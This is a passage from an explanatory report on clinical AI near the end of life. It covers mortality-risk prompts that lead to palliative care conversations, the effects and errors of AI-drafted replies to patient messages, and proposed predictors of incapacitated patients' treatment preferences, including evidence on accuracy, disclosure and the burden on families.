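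The prompts may also reach patients whom doctors tend to overlook. Among Pennsylvania patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, recorded conversations rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of encounters. In Tennessee, patients not recorded as non-Hispanic white were the least likely to see a palliative care specialist under usual care (3.9%) and the most likely to see one under the default (53.0%). The Tennessee comparison involved few patients and could be due to chance, but when a rule applies to everyone above a threshold, the offer depends less on an oncologist's assumptions about who would welcome it.

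Review boards waived individual consent for the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials because they considered the risk minimal, so nobody asked patients whether they wanted software to select them. The Tennessee patients did give consent before answering questions about their quality of life, but not before the software scored them. This can reasonably be defended, since hospitals already search records for patients who need a vaccination, and patients can refuse a palliative care visit just as they can refuse a flu shot. However, an offer of palliative care may tell patients something about how long they might live, which an offer of a flu shot rarely does.

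Suppose a nurse phones Mr Brandt to offer him palliative care, and he asks, "Why me, and why now?" The nurse could honestly answer that a score based on his records put him on a list and that his oncologist did not object. The nurse shouldn't say that his oncologist recommended the visit unless the oncologist did, since she may never have opened the message. He could also be frightened to hear about palliative care from a stranger before his doctor has mentioned it. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a trained coordinator with a tested script may make the subject less uncomfortable. Most of the patients in the trial said yes, but the researchers didn't ask the others how they felt after the call.

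Telling a patient the number itself is harder to justify. A model can rank patients well and still give misleading percentages. In the early Pennsylvania version, an estimate of 15% was enough to put a patient in the top 2% of risk, yet about half of that group died within six months. A doctor who passed on "15%" would have given some of these patients false comfort. The version in the first trial seems to have been better calibrated, but even a correct 35% can mislead someone who hears it as a settled outcome. The prompts avoided the problem by listing patients who "may benefit" from a conversation, which gave doctors a reason to raise the subject without having to quote a figure.

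The 88.3% of respondents who wanted all the details weren't asked whether these should include a computer's estimate. Clinics could reasonably tell patients as a routine that they use software to decide whom to approach, and discuss the estimate, its error rate and the doctor's own view with anyone who asks. The doctor may not be able to say much more. In a 2020 report by the health news site STAT, which Low (2020) reposted on his blog, several clinicians who used such tools said the algorithm's selections sometimes surprised them. The algorithm didn't show why it had selected a patient, and the clinicians still had to work out when and how to raise the subject.

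Patients also have a right to wonder who benefits if they choose less treatment. Nathan Moore, who helped develop the St Louis programme, told Healthcare Innovation's *How BJC HealthCare Got Better at Advanced Care Planning Discussions* that the cost of care near the end of life varies substantially with how long patients spend in hospice, and that hospital leaders find this easy to understand. Savings and good care often go together, because many people don't want to spend their last week in intensive care. But hospital leaders who see savings every month may become less interested in the patients who wanted every possible treatment. Measuring whether patients received the treatment they had asked for would be the best protection against this, but the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials did not measure it.

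### Patients the score gets wrong or never sees

By the end of the 40-week Pennsylvania trial, 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died, so almost two-thirds of the patients flagged to their doctors were still alive. A wrong flag does less harm here than one that sends a team urgently to a bedside, because a patient who lives another three years has lost little by talking about her wishes early. It does more harm if the oncologist treats it as a prognosis and stops suggesting treatments that might have worked. The trial did not report whether survival differed with and without the prompts, so it can't rule this out.

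Missed patients are the less visible problem. Only 3.4% of unflagged patients died, but the group was so large that it accounted for 622 of the 1,417 deaths (44%). A stricter threshold would miss even more. According to Physician's Weekly, a test of the model with a 40% threshold flagged 2.5% of patients, of whom 45.2% died within six months, compared with 3.1% of the rest. At those rates, the flagged group would include only about a quarter of the deaths. The trial's 10% threshold caught 56% of deaths, but it also produced many more prompts about people who survived.

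An oncologist might take the absence of a flag to mean that a conversation can wait, which would be an omission error. The Pennsylvania results are reassuring, since recorded conversations with unflagged patients rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of encounters. Manz and colleagues think the prompts got clinicians used to considering the risk of death in general. The weekly email also counted conversations with any patient, so clinicians had a reason to talk with unflagged patients too. A hospital that rewarded only conversations with flagged patients might see fewer conversations with the others.

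Some deaths are hard to predict early enough for any threshold to help. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* found a group of patients whose predicted risk rose only shortly before they died. These patients were less likely than others to receive the end-of-life care that guidelines recommend. A prompt triggered by the score would come when little time was left to talk.

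Other patients have no usable score because the records contain too little about them. The Tennessee trial excluded people with no earlier data in the electronic record, and its score used almost nothing that patients reported, apart from screening for depression and distress. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the score may have missed people with severe symptoms or relatives who were struggling to care for them. The 2024 Pennsylvania trial left out 205 patients without a valid mobile phone number. It also left out clinicians who treated only certain groups, such as leukaemia patients, partly because the model performed poorly for those groups.

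A patient with few medical records can also get a score that looks normal. When the Pennsylvania team trained its early model, it replaced missing laboratory results with the median and missing diagnosis counts with zero. If a clinic's software does the same for new patients, a woman who arrives with advanced cancer after years without a doctor will get a low score because she will seem to have average blood tests and no other illnesses. The list could show such patients separately, marked "not enough data", so that someone would have to look at them before Thursday's email went out.

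## Replies to patients drafted by AI

An AI-drafted reply reaches a patient only if a clinician sends it, whereas in Tennessee a palliative care referral went ahead unless the oncologist stopped it. But the clinician starts from a finished answer, often with an explanation of the symptom and a plan, and she has to notice anything she wouldn't have written herself.

Patients send their questions through a portal, which is a website or app linked to their medical record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* that nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal, and that message volume rose by 157% during the pandemic and stayed high. Clinicians answer many of these messages after hours, and hospitals hoped that AI drafts would save them time.

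### From the portal to the reply box

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how the process worked at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands:

1. A language model sorted the message into one of four categories: general, test results, medications or paperwork.
2. The software combined the message with instructions for that category and details from the record, such as the patient's age, allergies, medicines and future appointments.
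3. A second model, GPT-4, wrote a draft.
4. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, and chose to start with the draft or with a blank reply.

Clinicians couldn't send the draft directly from that screen. They had to open and review it first, although software can't verify whether someone has read a text.

Suppose Mrs Adler is home after pneumonia and writes that she is getting breathless on the stairs again. The AI draft says that breathlessness is common after pneumonia, recommends rest and short walks, and tells her to call if it gets worse. Without a draft, her doctor might have written only "Please come in this afternoon." If the doctor starts with the draft, she has to delete the advice to rest and think of the appointment herself. She could improve every sentence and still send the wrong plan, because the draft sets a default for the medical content as well as the wording.

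Choosing the blank reply doesn't remove this influence completely, because she has already seen the draft and may have anchored on it.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say the tool falls outside the European medical device rules because it has no medical purpose and provides no clinical decision support. This is harder to accept because drafts affect more than how doctors phrase their replies.

### Whose assessment the patient gets

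Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer messages from invented cancer patients. Each doctor replied to 26 messages unaided, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were clinically acceptable. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

The medical content changed too. Two other physicians sorted it into ten categories, and the edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to the replies doctors had written unaided. Compared with those unaided replies, the drafts were less likely to include instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next. They were more likely to include long explanations, self-care advice and a plan in case things got worse.

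The doctors' replies also became more alike. Agreement between doctors on the content was 0.10 when they wrote unaided and 0.52 when they edited the AI's drafts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own.

The instructions to the doctors could explain part of this. A doctor who has to make a draft acceptable can reasonably leave in a harmless paragraph that she would never have had time to write. It's harder to excuse her not telling the patient to come in, if she would have done so without the draft.

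*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in primary care messages at Dartmouth. The study compared clinicians' replies with drafts from three small language models that had no special training or instructions for the task.

| Share of replies that included | Clinicians | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment, such as the meaning of a symptom or test result | 34% | 89% |
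| A plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% |

The clinicians often asked for more information before deciding, while the models usually answered from the information they already had. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and had constant nausea. The model drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

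The comparison probably exaggerates the problem in clinics that use larger models. Many of the clinicians' replies also came from a few people who were paid to write ideal replies using a list of useful elements. Those replies may contain more questions than the replies of a doctor with 20 messages waiting. Training the models on the same elements raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms to 29%.

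A draft that a doctor would rewrite isn't necessarily wrong. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save only 24% of the editing, compared with 25% to 26% for drafts from the best models. Doctors evidently disagree a good deal about what to tell the same patient, so some of the change in Chen's experiment may have been from one reasonable answer to another.

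### Mistakes in a well-written draft

In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) in Chen's experiment, doctors judged that the draft would pose a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. A doctor checking the medical facts could miss this, because a reply to Mrs Adler could be accurate about breathlessness after pneumonia but fail to tell her that she needs to come in.

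These figures come from invented messages and a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to the current error rate, but they do show how rarely a doctor might meet a serious error. If she answers 20 messages a day, uses a draft for a fifth of them and 7% of those drafts are dangerous, she will see a dangerous one every three or four working days, after a dozen or so harmless ones. Dangerous drafts would still be frequent enough to matter to patients, though perhaps too rare to keep her suspicious of the drafts she reads.

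In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch such mistakes. Primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics reports that the doctors welcomed the drafts for saving time, but most missed critical mistakes. Counting the doctors who missed a mistake can make checking look worse than counting the mistakes missed, because a doctor who catches three errors out of four is still counted as missing one. Even so, catching those three doesn't help a patient who receives the fourth.

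As in the other experiments with planted errors, no real patient was at risk, but the doctors also had no other patients waiting. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-written documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters, suggests that checking is incomplete in practice too. Health professionals said they checked an average of 70% of these documents line by line, and those who trusted the software more checked less completely. Sixty-four percent of respondents had found a clinically relevant error. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of documents checked may be lower.

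### How often staff use the drafts

Clinic staff have not used most of the drafts, though rates differ widely between hospitals. The available figures come mainly from 2023 and 2024. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that staff at UCHealth in Colorado used 12% of 21,323 drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a rate of 19.4% for a New York health system. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports 38% among 323 staff in 13 specialties. In Groningen, clinicians started 58% of their replies with the draft.

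The Groningen figure overstates how much clinicians used the drafts. In more than half of the replies that began with a draft, the final text had less than a 10% word match with it, perhaps because some clinicians had clicked the wrong button. Only 227 of 919 replies (25%) kept more of the draft than that. The New York rate has a different problem, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 2025).

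The drafts have saved little time. In Groningen, clinicians who kept much of the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started with a blank reply. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began writing, compared with 34. The total time was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In New York, the median time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but staff also spent time reading drafts they didn't use. A study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying.

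Clinicians in Groningen and New York chose when to use a draft, so the 24 seconds saved in New York may partly reflect easier questions. The extra 19 seconds of reading in Groningen might improve safety if clinicians spent them checking the draft against the patient's message, in which case a hospital that judged the software by time saved would discourage those checks.

Better models will probably make drafts more popular. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without telling them which system had written each one. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to edit the newer systems' replies less. The study didn't measure editing time or establish that the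 replies were safe. If better drafts lead doctors to check less, total harm could fall much less than the error rate does, or even rise.

### Nurses and doctors

Nurses at UCHealth liked the drafts much more than doctors did. In the survey by English and colleagues, 11 of 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 doctors and advanced practice clinicians. Eight of the nurses and 12 of the other 43 saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information. English and colleagues suggest the difference arises because doctors receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model to answer. The survey included too few nurses to show what nurses elsewhere think, but other staff also seem to gain more than doctors. In the pilot across 13 specialties, drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians three seconds.

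Nine of the 12 nurses also said the drafts let them deal with more messages without forwarding them. This could be the largest benefit, because patients get answers sooner and doctors have fewer messages to deal with. But it also changes who makes the decision. Without a draft, a nurse might have forwarded Mrs Adler's message to a doctor, who would have decided whether to see her that afternoon. With a plausible draft on the screen, the nurse may answer it herself without the doctor knowing that Mrs Adler wrote.

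Drafts can also make a problem sound too urgent. One UCHealth patient described a thin yellowish liquid running from one nostril and asked whether to do anything before an annual check-up. The software, which had no information about the type of clinic, drafted a reply that raised the possibility of a leak of the fluid around the brain and recommended an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues considered this potentially appropriate for a neurosurgery clinic but not relevant to the clinic that received the message.

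### What patients think of the replies

Patients often prefer AI-drafted replies when they aren't told who wrote them. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or an AI had written each reply. The researchers randomly labelled it as human-written, labelled it as AI-written or left it unlabelled, so some labels were false.

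Participants were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI's replies and 75.6% of the doctors'. On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for how cared for the participants felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may explain much of the difference. But satisfaction is weak evidence of good medical advice. In one small experiment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, laypeople's satisfaction didn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information, and laypeople were more satisfied with doctors who wrote longer replies.

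The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on who had actually written the reply or how serious the subject was. A correctly labeled AI reply would therefore still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labeled doctor's reply.

Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients don't experience automation bias and may even have the reverse bias. Their experiment can't show this, because it measured how satisfied people were. A study of whether patients over-rely on AI would have to test whether they follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

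People seem to judge the doctor as well as the message. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed made-up advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 US adults. The advertisements were identical except that some said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

| | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
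|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, even when the doctor used it only for paperwork, but the effects were fairly small. The setting may have contributed, because an advertisement is an unusual place to learn about a doctor's software, and a stranger who advertises her use of AI may seem to be boasting about the wrong thing. No group saw an advertisement that mentioned a different new technology, so part of the effect may not be specific to AI. Patients who have known their doctor for years may also react differently. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their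 opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and many saw it as a sign of keeping up to date.

Still, the suspicion has some basis. In a US survey of 524 adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might rely too heavily on AI. The Boston oncologists kept most of the drafts' content, which would not ease that concern.

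### Whether to tell patients

Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, whether or not knowing makes them happier, and that hiding the source would worsen the power imbalance between patients and clinicians. Disclosure may also help catch mistakes. If Mrs Adler knows that software drafted the advice to rest, she may ask whether her doctor agrees with it.

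The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby doubts that a bare notice would mean much to patients. A full account of the technology, its risks and its benefits might overwhelm people who trust their clinicians to make the right decisions. Patients could also stop reading a notice that appears at the bottom of every message.

A more serious objection is that patients might ignore good advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labelled "AI" or "human + AI" than when it was labelled "human physician". If the advice is to go to the emergency department tonight, a label that puts off even a few patients could lead to a death. But these participants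 were reading about other people's problems, and a clinic should probably phone a patient with advice that urgent.

Some of the trust that hospitals lose by disclosing AI use is also trust they hadn't earned. Participants in Cavalier's experiment rated unlabelled replies about as highly as those labelled as a doctor's, probably because they assumed a doctor had written them. A hospital that doesn't disclose AI use benefits from that assumption when it is false. It also risks losing more trust if patients find out later, which these experiments didn't measure. Disclosure lowered satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point, so the case for telling patients is stronger. The same reasoning applies to AI-written updates for families.

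The wording of a disclosure is harder to get right. Of five statements that Cavalier and colleagues offered in a follow-up survey, the most popular said that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That would be fair if the doctor had decided on the plan and the software had only helped her phrase it. If the doctor had accepted the software's plan and changed only the greeting, the statement would reassure the patient without telling her that the plan came from the software, which is what she would most want to know. UCHealth's drafts carried a plainer line, "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by the name of the clinician or staff member. But even that is untrue if the person named sends the draft unchanged. "Drafted by software, reviewed and approved by Dr. T." would be accurate whether or not she edited the draft, provided that she had reviewed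 it.

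## Relatives deciding for a patient who cannot

Unlike a patient who can write back to disagree with an AI-drafted reply, a patient who is unconscious or severely confused needs somebody else to decide for her. This person, usually a relative, is called the surrogate. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when they faced an important choice about treatment. Bioethicists have proposed software that would tell surrogates what the patient would probably have chosen. Relatives can already ask a chatbot about anything the doctors have told them.

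### The choice the patient would have made

Suppose Mrs Adler is back in hospital, sedated and on a ventilator, and her kidneys are failing. Dialysis and several more weeks of intensive care might get her home, probably much weaker than before. The alternative is to stop intensive care and keep her comfortable, and the doctors ask her daughter which to choose.

In many countries the daughter's duty is substituted judgment, which means choosing as her mother would have chosen, not as the daughter would choose for herself or thinks best for her mother. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate this into a question of fact and a moral claim. The factual question, which is the only part better data can help with, is what Mrs Adler would decide in this situation if she were able to. The moral claim is that the right decision is the one she would make.

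If Mrs Adler wrote an advance directive, a document that sets out her wishes for treatment, her daughter should follow it. If she didn't, her daughter has to decide based on Mrs Adler's values, past choices and remarks. She should turn to her mother's best interests only if she can't infer her mother's wishes from these. Funer and Hempeler point out that many people never write a directive, and that existing ones are often too vague to help. If a patient had refused "extraordinary measures", for example, her relatives still wouldn't know whether that included three weeks of dialysis.

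### How often relatives guess wrong

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a relative decided correctly, so they describe imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, to people who can still answer and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, and those chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law.

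That average covers a wide range. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists results from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Much depends on how predictable the answer is. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
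| Surrogate predicts "wants it" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts "refuses it" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 patients, or 96%. But a stranger who said "wants it" every time would have been right about 195. Only five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates recognised one of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

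Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed in 95.1% of cases by chance alone. They agreed in 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or 0.18, which is poor. Five refusals are too few to conclude that surrogates judge patients' wishes poorly. Software can also get a misleadingly high agreement score if most people want the same treatment.

The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's preferences beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. In the review that found 68% accuracy, earlier discussions made no significant difference. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were on average 29% more accurate, and in another small study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussions seem mainly to make surrogates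 less likely to say they don't know. If that is all they do, they make relatives more confident without making them more accurate. Mrs Adler may once have said over dinner that she never wanted to live "on machines". Her daughter could now take that to rule out even three weeks, when Mrs Adler could have meant the rest of her life.

Some relatives may be trying to do what is best for the patient rather than predict what the patient would choose. In one study of surrogates, who were mostly white, educated American women, 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. If a daughter thinks following her mother's wishes would be bad for her mother, a more accurate prediction of those wishes wouldn't change her mind.

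### What the decision does to the family

Yamamoto (2025), in *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making*, surveyed 60 people in Japan who had made a serious decision for a hospital patient, most often about life-sustaining treatment. On average, they rated the mental burden at 7.9 out of 10. Forty-nine had discussed the decision with their family, but only 18 had drawn on past discussions with the patient. Ten hadn't consulted any health professional.

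Relatives who understood the treatments better reported less stress. Good explanations may have calmed them, or the most distressed may have taken in less of what they heard. Of the 41 who described support they had hoped for, 22 mentioned a prognosis and four wanted the professionals to decide. Many of these relatives evidently lacked medical information, which a prediction of the patient's wishes wouldn't give them. Mrs Adler's daughter, for example, may know that her mother would accept dialysis if it got her home to her garden, but she doesn't know whether dialysis would achieve that.

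Hospitals have struggled to lighten this burden by other means. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes an attempt to give families of intensive care patients better emotional support and communication. The relatives rated the communication more highly but were no less burdened. In another study, meetings led by palliative care specialists didn't reduce relatives' anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

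### Building a preference predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor based on population data. According to Funer and Hempeler, it would work as follows:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various medical situations.
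2. A statistical model estimates how these characteristics are related to the choices.
3. When a patient can't decide, staff enter her characteristics and the treatment in question.
4. The model returns the probability that she would want the treatment.

If 1,000 of the people surveyed resemble Mrs Adler and 640 of them would refuse dialysis in her situation, the model will estimate about a 64% chance that she would refuse. That may be an excellent estimate for the group, but it can't show whether she is one of the 640 or one of the other 360.

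*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version meant to reflect the individual more closely. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on material such as Mrs Adler's emails, social media posts and medical records. This changes the probability of each next word, so that the model's text becomes more like hers. While she was still well, she could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments and say how much each source should count. Later, her daughter or a doctor could ask the model what she would choose.

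*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) points out that a model can write like Mrs Adler without correctly predicting what she would want. If she once told a friend in an email that she would never accept dialysis, her family would do better to read the email than to ask the model, because fine-tuning strips away the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer in her style, based on patterns in what other people have written. Her daughter would have no way to tell whether the answer came from something Mrs Adler wrote or from those patterns.

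Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find passages relevant to the decision in the patient's messages and documents and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. This is probably the better design for a patient who wrote about illness. But a person's attitude to risk may show only in hundreds of small choices that reveal little individually, and a predictive model might detect it. A search tool can also mislead if it finds nine of a patient's remarks but misses a tenth in which she changed her mind.

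The population version would therefore show the family a percentage, while the search tool would show them Mrs Adler's own sentences. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a prototype somewhere between the two. The software presents a person with scenarios, learns from her responses how she weighs things like longevity, comfort and independence, and suggests a treatment for a new situation. It also shows which values led to the suggestion and where they conflict. A daughter who saw this could at least object that her mother cared less about independence than the display indicates.

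### Tests against partners

The best direct comparison between AI and relatives is a Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data likely to be in a medical record, and a third on more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers more accurately than the participants' partners did.

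The best model reached 70.6% accuracy. The researchers measured this by cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on four-fifths of the people and testing it on the rest, whose answers it had not seen. That accuracy would be much better than assuming everyone wanted resuscitation if 50% of people did, but barely better if 68% did. Doing better than a spouse is still useful, because a hospital would otherwise ask the spouse. But the study asked only one question about one treatment, and the participants' answers didn't determine whether they would receive it.

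The Swiss models didn't imitate anyone's writing, so they aren't a test of the language model that Earp's team proposed. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng came a little closer by giving GPT-4 some of a person's choices between treatments and asking it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A short questionnaire at a routine appointment might therefore provide most of the information such a model can use, though 64% accuracy would still mean many mistakes in decisions about life support.

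Two higher figures need more caution. NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and its early prototype, but doesn't say how many people took part or whether they chose before seeing the software's suggestion. If they saw the suggestion first, some of the agreement may be anchoring. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the other figure, about 85%, from a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values. Marchegiani objects that this model had access to the interview transcript when it answered, whereas a fine-tuned model would not. The study's questions also weren't about treatment.

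No hospital has adopted a preference predictor for real decisions. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) blame the predictors' design in *Patient preference predictors revisited*. The proposals treat a predictor as a substitute for an advance directive, producing a few general preferences meant to apply everywhere. After a severe brain injury, however, the choices change as the prognosis becomes clearer, and the family and doctors have to reconsider together. A prediction that Mrs Adler "would accept intensive care" might be right at first but useless a few days later.

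Even a hospital that tried such a predictor would struggle to measure its accuracy. If Mrs Adler dies after the doctors stop treatment, nobody can ask her whether she wanted that. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest questioning people close to losing capacity, comparing their answers with predictions made from earlier data, and asking them again after recovery where possible. This would provide much better evidence than another survey of healthy people.

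### A percentage as a reason

Supporters mainly argue that a tool more accurate than surrogates would give more patients the care they wanted. If surrogates get about a third of decisions wrong, some patients receive treatment they would have refused and others miss treatment they would have accepted. In published tests, predictors have been about as accurate as relatives or slightly more accurate, so the argument currently depends more on how much they might improve.

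Critics reply that a correct guess isn't enough to respect somebody's autonomy. Suppose most widowed women of Mrs Adler's age and religion refuse dialysis, and software predicts from this that she would too. She might be offended to learn that the matter was decided this way, even if she would have refused dialysis herself. The critics think her surrogate should decide for reasons she would recognise as her own. The personalized predictor is meant to meet this objection, but Marchegiani argues that it still relies on what other people want whenever the patient's own data don't cover the question.

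Relatives generalise too, which weakens the objection. A daughter who thinks "no woman of 74 would want that" is making a crude prediction from a sample of perhaps five women. Patients may also want statistics to be part of the decision. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Using a predictor would respect Mrs Adler's wishes about how others should decide for her if she had asked for one, but would override them if she had been among the 15.2%, however accurate it was.

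Funer and Hempeler make a stronger objection, drawing on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock. An advance directive is an act of will, while a prediction is only evidence of a preference. When Mrs Adler signs a refusal of dialysis, she has made a decision that others ought to respect. If a model estimates a 95% probability that she would have signed, that does not mean she has made the decision. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors could help where no directive exists, but they would put at least as much effort into helping people plan ahead.

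The two projects could be combined. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have a predictor draft a directive, which the person corrects and approves while she is still well. The prediction then becomes her own choice, if she really considers it. Judging by how doctors treat pre-written text, many people would probably leave most of the draft unchanged. It would be safer to have her fill in the form herself first, and then show her where her answers differ from the prediction.

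People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. This limits every method that relies on past wishes. If 30% of preferences change, even a perfect record of what Mrs Adler wanted last year would be wrong about three times in ten. Directives and relatives' memories go out of date as well, but a daughter who visits every week may notice that her mother has grown more attached to life since her grandson was born. A model trained on ten years of emails may give the old view more weight because more of the emails express it.

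### Relief or another source of guilt

The argument from relief doesn't depend on predictors being more accurate than relatives. A daughter who suspects that her mother would refuse dialysis may feel less alone with the decision if a predictor suggests the same. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) treats easing the surrogate's burden as a separate justification, worthwhile even if the software does nothing for the patient's autonomy.

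The argument is humane, but there is little evidence for it. To test it, researchers would have to measure surrogates' distress after they had used a predictor in real, or at least realistic, decisions. The failure of the family meetings shows that well-meant help can be useless or even harmful.

A predictor could also add to the burden when its estimate contradicts what a relative believes. Suppose the daughter is certain that her mother would want to continue treatment, but the predictor gives a 70% chance that she would refuse. If the daughter continues treatment and her mother dies slowly, she may remember the 70% for years. If she stops treatment, she may feel that she abandoned her mother because of a prediction. Her certainty before she saw the estimate may have protected her, even though confident relatives are often wrong.

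Letting surrogates choose whether to see the prediction would spare those who don't want to see it, but confident relatives would also decline, and a predictor is supposed to correct their mistakes. The hospital therefore has to decide whether the patient's interests or the surrogate's come first. Because the patient is the one being treated, there is a good case for showing the surrogate the prediction if the patient asked for this in advance, and otherwise letting the surrogate choose.

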